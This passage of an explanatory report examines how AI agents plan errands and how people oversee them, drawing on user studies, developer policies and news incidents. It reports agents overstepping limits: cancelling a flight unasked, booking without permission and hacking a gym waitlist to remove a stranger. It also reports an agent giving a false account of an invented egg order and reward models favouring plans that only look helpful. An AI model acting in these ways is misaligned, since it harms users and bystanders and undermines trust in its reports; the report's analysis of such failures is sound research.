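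This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan. A plan counts as helpful if people using it answer correctly and quickly. Because better problem solvers might happen to get one of the plans more often, the researchers used a standard model from educational testing to separate the person from the plan:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. A second equation does the same for time. Of two plans for the same question, the one with the lower β is more helpful.

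The majority preferred the more helpful plan for 52 percent of the math questions and 56 percent of the trivia questions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Language models' predictions were little better, and none exceeded 63 percent.

Those percentages somewhat understate people's judgment. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the researchers must sometimes have labeled the wrong plan as more helpful, and some pairs were probably about equally good. Another result doesn't depend on those labels. Participants who happened to get the plan they preferred were generally no faster or more accurate than those who got the plan they had rejected. So it wasn't simply that people knew which plan suited them individually but were outvoted.

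People seem to have judged plans by appearance. They preferred plans with fewer steps, and for trivia they preferred plans that repeated words from the question. For a question about the notable works of the director Andrew Stanton, one plan was to look for his major films, and the other was to look for his "biggest box office hit". People preferred the livelier wording of the second plan, which led several of them to the page for *John Carter*. Everyone who used the first plan got the answer, compared with two-thirds of those who used the second.

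Ratings are still partly useful for judging whether an agent honored someone's preferences. If the user would rather have peonies than roses on the table, then peonies are the right choice. People can also confirm anything visible in the plan, such as one long table or a total under $900. A rating is much weaker evidence of how the plan will work out, including how loud the restaurant gets at nine on a Saturday and whether the grandmother can manage the walk from the parking lot. A single score mixes all of these. A plan might even score higher for leaving out a tedious but necessary step, like confirming the number of guests a week ahead.

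*To the Globe (TTG)* (2024) tested a system that turns a written request into an itinerary. Participants said they would need to make extensive comparisons, often over many hours, to judge whether an itinerary was the best available, so the researchers asked for ratings of value and efficiency instead.

This is more serious because developers use such preferences to train reward models, which score a language model's answers while it learns. On the trivia questions, six reward models picked the plan that people preferred 60 to 66 percent of the time, but the more helpful plan only 51 to 53 percent of the time. An agent trained with them could get better at writing plans that look helpful without getting better at helping. Balepur and colleagues want developers to also collect evidence of what happens when people use the plans. They would still take preferences into account, since a system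 designed only to improve results could become paternalistic.

### What people stop adding once they have a draft

A draft can also affect what people contribute themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to write the steps for organizing four imaginary events: a camping trip, a dinner party, a staff retreat and a recruitment event. Advice from GPT-4 was available beside the text box. The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each piece of advice to see whether people would add it.

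In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they chose to see it for 81 percent of the events. The missing step appeared in 15 percent of the plans written with advice and 30 percent of those written without it. But people who turned the advice down may have been better planners to begin with, so in the second experiment the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. They also removed three steps instead of one.

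| Second experiment | Without advice | With advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of a model plan's steps that people included | 44% | 56% |
| Share of the removed steps that people included | 25% | 18% |

The advice made plans more complete overall but made people less likely to think of things it had left out. By the researchers' measure, a quarter of the plans written with advice were at least 80 percent similar to it, compared with 1 percent of plans written without advice. The chance to win $10 for the most complete plan may have encouraged people to copy the advice, since it was long.

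For an errand, the draft would help with the steps that every dinner party needs, but it would hurt where it leaves out what only the user knows, such as the cousins' quarrel, and those are the details it is most likely to miss. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the removed steps belonged to events that nobody was going to hold. People may be better at remembering their own cousins' quarrel than a step in an imaginary camping trip.

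Still, the finding is a reason to ask for the user's own list before showing a draft, although neither experiment tested that order. Bond and colleagues advise doing the same before showing any ready-made list of objectives.

### Which stage a person should check

An agent also has to decide whether to show the user its plan, its individual actions or both. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested these options with 248 people and six everyday tasks. An assistant running on GPT-3.5 wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest only watched. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

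| Task | Original plan | Watched only | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | Good | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book a return flight | Good | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a week in Japan | Good | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

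Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange, where the original plan combined two transactions into one step and the assistant carried out only one of them. Editing did harm when the plan was already good, most clearly with the alarm. Checking the actions made a reliable difference only for the trip to Japan. The assistant's plan for that trip was fine, but it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and someone watching each action could catch that mistake.

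People were poor at spotting which plans were flawed. Among those who couldn't edit, 79 to 97 percent trusted each of the flawed plans. Being involved didn't improve this, and it made the work more tiring and left people less confident.

An agent probably shouldn't ask the user to proofread a ten-step plan. The user can tell it more once it has real itineraries to choose between, especially if it lists the requests each one fails to meet. Even that is a weak safeguard. When people checked the actions, more than three-quarters of the trips to Japan still went wrong, even though the participants, like the people who played the operator in Ask2Decide, had the requirements in writing.

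GPT-3.5 was already old when the study appeared, and current agents make far fewer mistakes of this kind. That leaves less for a person to fix, but a careless edit can still do as much damage. The participants were also checking someone else's requirements for a bonus of five pence per correct result, and users who will be on the flight themselves may read more carefully.

### Learning to delegate by rehearsing

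He and colleagues fixed each person's level of involvement in advance. In practice, people can start by checking everything and gradually check less. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that supports this for people who organize university seminars. It emails speakers, tracks who has replied, and proposes what to do next. Before it contacts anyone, the organizer can rehearse with simulated speakers, who might ignore an invitation or ask for travel money. A simulated day of correspondence takes a minute or two.

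The system turns the organizer's decisions into written rules. In the paper's worked example, a speaker asks to present over Zoom, which no rule covers, so the system stops and asks the organizer. The organizer types "Zoom is allowed", and the system will apply that to later requests without asking again.

Ten people used the system on two consecutive days. They became more comfortable leaving the planning to it, with ratings rising from roughly 5 to 6.5 out of 7. For emails, the ratings depended on who pressed send:

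| Task left to the system | Before | After two sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting emails | about 5.7 | about 6.8 |
| Drafting and sending emails | about 3 | about 4.3 |

Participants still wanted to decide anything unusual themselves, and several valued the system most for stopping when something came up that the rules didn't cover. One said they skimmed more because they knew it "won't just execute something random". Participants were also reluctant to let it email speakers to ask for clarification, and this barely changed over the two days. To write such an email, the system has to notice what is unclear and decide how to raise it, and a rule can't easily cover either. An errand agent might similarly confirm a restaurant booking by itself, but it should show the user a message asking an aunt whether she'll come if her brother does before sending it.

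Two organizers then used the system for three real events, inviting 27 speakers and approving every action. Rehearsal had prepared them for questions about funding and scheduling conflicts, but not for a professor who replied "check back in two months". One organizer changed her rules when she began inviting more senior guests, waiting four working days instead of two before sending a reminder. The other gradually stopped reading the longer drafts in full.

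Growing comfort is good only if the system is reliable, and the study measured comfort much more thoroughly than mistakes. It had no comparison group, and all the participants used AI daily, so they might have relaxed just as much by the second day without the written rules. In a separate test on 100 messages, the system correctly judged whether a message fell outside its rules 93 percent of the time. If that rate held for twelve replies to a party invitation, there would be about a 58 percent chance of at least one misjudgment. Many misjudgments would only lead to unnecessary questions, but the rest would be mistakes that people had stopped checking for.

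Rehearsal can also create preferences, since it makes people decide things they hadn't thought about. That is often useful. But suppose a simulated cousin asks to bring her new boyfriend, and the user says "sure". If the agent stores this as a rule for everyone, a dinner for twelve could become a dinner for twenty. The agent should ask whether the answer applies only to the cousin or to every guest.

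### Asking how it went

Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive or Neutral?*, ran a randomized experiment with 282 users of Tern, an AI trip planner. They told the chatbot to be enthusiastic or neutral, or gave it no instructions about tone. Users wrote longer messages to the enthusiastic version, and they bought more subscriptions with either the enthusiastic or the neutral version than with the one given no instructions. Message length and subscription sales don't show whether the chatbot's tone led to better trips.

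The studies trade realism for control in different ways.

| Study | What people planned | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | Their own past and future trips | How people described their planning |
| Balepur and colleagues | Nothing; they followed plans for math and trivia | Preferences, accuracy and speed |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Imaginary events | Completeness, missing steps and confidence |
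| He and colleagues | Assigned errands in a simulation | Plan quality, correct results and trust |
| Long and colleagues | Simulated seminars, then three real events | Comfort, effort and organizers' opinions |
| Jirpongopas and colleagues | Their own trips | Message length, subscriptions and clicks |

Interviews can reveal a wish that nobody thought to test, such as not wanting four museums in three days, but they can't show that handling it well improves the trip. The experiments assigned people at random, so they can establish effects, but only on tasks that took minutes and whose results nobody had to live with. The seminar organizers came closest to doing a real errand with real consequences, but there were only two of them, and nobody asked the speakers or the audience what they thought.

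Almost no studies measure people's satisfaction with the result itself. *Customized Tourist Navigation in Urban Contexts Following General Trends and Individual Preferences* (2026) comes closest. It tested a walking-route planner in the Italian town of Viterbo from November 2024 to February 2026, and reports that 54 percent of the tourists who tried it were very satisfied and about 34 percent were satisfied. It also reports finding no earlier study of similar planners that evaluated users' satisfaction. But the tourists were rating a suggested route through one town, which is a small part of a trip, and they might have enjoyed an afternoon in Viterbo enough to rate almost any route highly.

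Other studies stop before the trip or lack a comparison group. *AlterAtlas* (2026), in which 11 people planned trips with the help of simulated travelers, warns that its results may not reflect how the itineraries would work on an actual trip. *Relationship Between Tourism and Artificial Intelligence* surveyed foreign visitors to Istanbul about every stage of their trip, including afterward, but only those who had used ChatGPT.

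A direct test wouldn't have to be very large. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two groups takes about 16/d² people in each, where d is the smallest difference the experiment should detect, in standard deviations. Tern's 282 users formed three groups of about 94. If all of them had said after returning how much they enjoyed their trips, that would have been enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Many wouldn't have answered, so a real study would need more users.

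To find out whether an agent honored unstated wishes, researchers would also need a record of those wishes from before the planning began. Writing the wishes down could change them, so only half of the users should do it. The researchers should ask about the event within a day and again a month later, given how differently students remembered their spring breaks. For a birthday dinner, they should also ask the sister, because she may have told the host she loved it just to be polite.

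## Reports from agents in ordinary use

People now use AI agents to get dinner reservations, plan trips and sort their inboxes, according to Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). Most public information about how these agents behave comes from the companies that make them and from users who post about mishaps. Companies want to look good and users mostly post about surprises, but their accounts cover errands involving real money, restaurants and guests.

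### What the agents do and where they stop

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, to let a ChatGPT agent, which the company calls a "dot", pay for things like a sweater or a hotel room. According to OpenAI's release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the user first reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The feature is reaching Pro subscribers in the United States first. AARP reports that an earlier version of the agent also asked before making a purchase or sending an email, and was trained to refuse risky jobs such as bank transfers.

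Fortune (2026) reported that Visa put its payment network inside ChatGPT in June, which could let the chatbot buy from any merchant that accepts Visa. OpenAI's previous attempt, Instant Checkout, made errors, and few merchants adopted it because of the fee. According to Fortune, Visa expects that people will need time to trust agents with their shopping, and that at first most purchases will wait until the customer approves a notification.

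Anthropic, by contrast, announced in October 2026 that most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would by default stop asking users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check instead allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task.

Instinct, a newer assistant, works by text message or phone call. Product Hunt's *Instinct* lists bookings, rides, shopping, flights and inbox cleanup among the assistant's tasks, and describes it as invite-only. Skift (2026) reported in September that Instinct could book and rebook trips from a text thread, but considered reliability the harder test. Some users say it has acted without their permission.

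Sellers can also block agents from buying. Stoltz (2026) reports in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. An agent planning a family trip may therefore have to find the flight and leave the booking to the user.

Approving payments protects the user from only some mistakes. The Wallet screen appears at the right moment for a nonrefundable deposit, but it shows only the merchant, items, total and card, so the user could approve an accurate screen for a restaurant with a flight of stairs at the door. An invitation that gives away the surprise costs nothing, so it wouldn't trigger a payment screen.

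### What developers want their agents to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, says that before an agent books a trip, it and the user should share an understanding of its "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, how much money, time and access it may use, and when it has to stop for approval. The agent should use this step to settle the most important uncertainties, without asking for so many trivial confirmations that the user starts approving everything out of habit. After that it has to stay within the scope, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest.

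In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London on March 15–18, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the assistant to book everything. The assistant first summarizes its plan. It says it will book flights that arrive on March 15 and return on March 18, preferably nonstop, and three nights near Canary Wharf. It will spend no more than $4,000 and finish within 24 hours. It then asks for corrections and permission to start.

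A summary like this is an easy way to catch a wrong guess about a fact the user left out. The user didn't make clear whether March 15 was the departure or arrival date, and flights from San Francisco to London usually land the next day. The $4,000 budget is a bigger problem, because the user never mentioned one. Someone who hasn't thought about a budget may accept the figure just because it is there, as people did with defaults in the laboratory. The assistant could look up real prices first or ask for a limit.

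For smaller gaps, OpenAI wants the assistant to assume that the user has roughly the preferences of an average, reasonable person. If the request is unclear, the assistant should make a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. It should be most careful with anything irreversible. Assuming average preferences seems right for a first guess, but the study of life stories suggests that it will be wrong for a sizable minority of users, who can object only if the assistant states the assumption.

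OpenAI also limits how much initiative an assistant may take. The assistant can advise someone who is having trouble with a peer, but it should never message the peer to sort things out. An agent that knows about the sister's feuding cousins could therefore suggest seating them apart, but it shouldn't write to either of them.

OpenAI added its rules for agents in September 2025, and its summary of the August 2026 revision in *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to them. The rules are partly a target, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models don't yet fully follow them.

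Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes a person's immediate desires, their final goals and the unstated standards a response should meet. In the birthday request, the immediate desire is a table for twelve, the final goal is an evening the sister enjoys, and the unstated standards include an entrance the grandmother can use. The distinction helps an agent notice what is missing from a request, but the agent still has to decide whether to ask about it.

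Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. But it argues against rules that make people approve every action. It thinks good oversight depends on whether people can see what the agent is doing and step in when it matters.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want agents to ask about important ambiguities and think constant confirmations do harm. They differ mainly in when they expect the user to be involved. OpenAI wants the user and agent to agree on a budget and a deadline at the start, and wants the agent to check back before exceeding either. Anthropic relies more on questions during the work, user interruptions, and automated checks. For a birthday dinner, OpenAI's approach looks safer, because the user probably won't be watching when the agent pays the deposit. Anthropic's approach makes more sense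 for programming, the subject of most of Anthropic's evidence.

### How often Claude asks and people interrupt

Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, its programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest were single actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the interactions because privacy limits kept the researchers from reading them.

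With more experience, Claude Code users gave up approving each action but interrupted more often. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's message until Claude stops.)

| | New users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions in which Claude could act without any approvals | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. The product asks for approval by default, so some users may just have needed time to find the setting that changes this. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

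The two groups may also be different kinds of people. The figure of over 40 percent is for users with about 750 sessions, and the approval data covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anthropic published the study in mid-February, so the users with about 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Claude also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it did so more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic sorted 500,000 of Claude's stops and 500,000 human interruptions by reason. The most common reasons were:

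| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
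| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Claude offered a choice far more often than it asked what a vague request meant. That would often be the better method in an errand, since people recognize many of their wishes only when they see real options. But in the largest group of interruptions, the user had to supply something that Claude hadn't asked for or had got wrong. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

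Habits from programming may not carry over to errands. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions by customers' agents, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers can reasonably let an agent work first and correct it later because they can test the code before anyone else uses it, while a host who has an agent plan a dinner has no similar way to test it before the guests arrive.

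Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8 percent of these agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is reassuring for most purposes, but the share of errands that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If planning each dinner took 125 actions, mostly searches and page views, and one of them was paying a nonrefundable deposit, then every dinner would include an irreversible action even though only 0.8 percent of all the actions were irreversible.

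### What people are willing to hand over

Surveys suggest that many people like the idea of delegating to AI. In a survey of more than 25,000 shoppers in 16 countries by the marketing agency VML, reported by Marketing-Interactive, 52 percent looked forward to having AI act for them in personal shopping, and 48 percent were excited about AI dealing with brands to get them the products and prices they want.

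The sample is large, but someone could honestly say they look forward to using an agent and still refuse to let it pay for anything. The seminar organizers who used DoubleAgents made a similar distinction between drafting emails and sending them. A marketing agency also has some interest in finding that shoppers are enthusiastic. A more useful survey would ask separately about searching, messaging, booking and paying, and give an amount of money for each.

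### When approving becomes a habit

An agent that asks permission for everything can make the user careless. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests for permission to take a single action. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the actions were probably harmless. But many users avoid the requests altogether. Sixty-two percent had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and a quarter of sessions began with the requests switched off.

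An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

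The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the results, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but notes that the check would still have missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protection from malicious instructions.

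People approve plans less readily than single commands. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. A plan is about what the user wants, while a request to run one command is usually about a technical detail. Rejecting a plan shows that the user was paying attention, but not that they found a real flaw, and people in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment were poor at finding flaws.

An errand agent would therefore do better to ask about a few things the user has views on, such as the choice of restaurant, than to request permission for every search and phone call. It could ask for separate approval only for the deposit and the messages to guests. When deciding whether a question is worth asking, the agent should consider both the annoyance of the interruption and the risk that the user will read the next question less carefully. If the agent has already asked about the napkins and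 the parking, the user may not read the cancellation terms.

An automated check can't replace the user in an errand as easily as in programming. Anthropic designed its check to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. A check like that could stop a payment to a suspicious website, but it would probably allow a deposit at a loud restaurant, because the payment is normal and only the user knows that their sister hates noise.

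### Eggs, a canceled flight and a gym class

In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith posted on X that an AI agent had 72 eggs delivered to his house. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reproduces his exchange with the agent, which had put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart. The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of Smith's shopping list, but Smith replied that the list had no such line. The agent then said it had added the eggs for no reason.

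The agent invented the egg order rather than misunderstanding something Smith wanted, so asking him more about his tastes would not have helped. The agent's explanations are also weak evidence, since the first one was false. It could have caught the mistake by comparing the cart with the list before checkout. According to the agent's message, Smith checked out the cart himself, so he could have caught it too. If that is right, the 72 eggs arrived even though a person had completed the purchase.

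The best-known complaints about Instinct are of a different kind. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) describes three of them. One user wrote on X that when he asked about a flight's cancellation terms, the assistant canceled the flight before he had seen what canceling would cost. Another post was about a man in Los Angeles who had to pay $200 after the assistant made a restaurant reservation he hadn't authorized. (This is a no-show fee in the headline but a cancellation fee in the article.) Business Insider reported the third case, in which the booking service Resy temporarily suspended a user's account after the assistant flooded the service with reservation attempts.

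The flight request was clear. The user wanted information, but the assistant took an action that he hadn't requested and might not be able to undo. Perhaps it went through the airline's cancellation pages to find the terms and confirmed the cancellation by mistake. Whatever the reason, a rule to stop before canceling anything would have prevented the loss. In the restaurant case, the assistant likewise needed to stop before booking. These failures resemble the traps in the Wajo test.

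The gym class is the only one of these cases where an unstated limit clearly mattered. ABC in Australia reported that a user named Andrew had asked AI to book him a class. According to TechRadar's retelling, *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class was harmless*, the agent also hacked the waitlist to move him up and removed someone ahead of him. The article's headline gives the request as "move me to the top of the list" and names Claude and OpenClaw.

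If those were the words, the agent followed them literally. But nearly anyone who said them to a receptionist would mean "if you can do it fairly". TechRadar asks whether the AI is at fault when people don't define its limits, and promises in its headline a safeguard to add to every prompt. An extra sentence may well help, but people can't list every unfair way to get into a gym class. The agent also shouldn't need to ask whether it may remove a stranger from a waitlist. Under OpenAI's rules, which cover this case in general terms, the assistant should prefer methods that cause little disruption to other people as well as to the user.

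| What the user wanted | What the agent did | Likely cause | What could have prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groceries from a list | Added 72 eggs | Invention | Comparing the cart with the list |
| Cancellation terms for a flight | Canceled the flight | An action beyond the request | Stopping before anything irreversible |
| No restaurant reservation | Made one, which led to a $200 fee | An action without permission | Asking before booking |
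| A place in a gym class | Removed someone else from the waitlist | An unstated limit on how to get it | A general rule against unfair methods |

Better elicitation would have helped little in any of these cases. The agents mostly needed to check their own work and to stop before certain actions. That may partly reflect which failures become news, since an agent that booked a dull restaurant because it never asked about noise would not have made a headline.

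### Who bears the loss

Direct Message News argues that investors in assistants like Instinct are betting that sellers, card companies and users will absorb the losses from the assistants' mistakes. It points out that the rules for reversing card charges were written with human fraud in mind, and that the law on acting for another person assumes the agent is a person or a company. This is a news site's analysis, not a legal opinion, but it raises a practical problem for anyone who connects a credit card to an agent.

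OpenAI says that people who pay through ChatGPT Wallet keep their card's protections for qualifying disputes. But a user who has approved the merchant, items and total with a fingerprint may find it harder to argue that the purchase was unauthorized, even if they barely looked at the screen.

Who pays also affects how often an agent will ask. Suppose a booking has a 3 percent chance of leading to a $200 fee, and one question would remove that risk. The question saves $6 on average. If the maker has to refund such fees, it has a reason to have the agent ask. If the user pays them, the maker mostly notices that questions annoy people, and may design the agent to ask too seldom. A refund promise would therefore compensate users and also encourage the maker to have the agent ask when it should. It wouldn't help with losses that nobody can refund, such as a spoiled surprise.

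Some losses fall on people who never chose to use an agent, such as the person who lost a place on the gym's waitlist. Landymore also mentions a user of Meta's agent, Muse, who said it had given his address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace without his knowledge and sent them to his home. If an agent gave a party's address to the wrong person, all twelve guests could be affected, not only the user.

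Konsel-Taylor (2026), in *AI can plan your dream event*, recommends using AI for ideas when planning expensive events and leaving the final decision to people. She advises confirming bookings directly with the venue and speaking to a person before sending money. She runs an event-planning company, so she has a business interest in this conclusion. Still, calling the venue takes a few minutes and would reveal a booking that doesn't exist.

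### The disappointments nobody posts about

Stories about agents can't establish how often they fail. After describing the three complaints about Instinct, Direct Message News writes, "These are not edge cases. They are the product." Three complaints can't support that claim without a count of the errands Instinct has run. If agents ran a million errands a day and one in 10,000 went badly wrong, there would be 100 stories every day, even though the agents were very reliable. If one errand in five also ended in a mediocre dinner, there would be 200,000 disappointments a day, and people would post about almost none of them.

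A survey that Konsel-Taylor cites comes closer to a rate. In September 2026, Greetwell found that one in six travelers who had used AI recommendations had been sent to a place or activity that didn't exist. This counts only a mistake that travelers are bound to notice. People who went to a real but second-rate museum, because the agent never learned that they prefer gardens, would have nothing to report and often wouldn't know that they had missed anything.

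Company data covers an enormous number of sessions, but it records what people clicked, not how they felt about the result a week later. A user who gives up on correcting the agent and accepts the second-best restaurant looks the same in the data as one who is delighted with it. If Smith did check out the cart himself, the store's records would show the 72 eggs as an ordinary, approved purchase.
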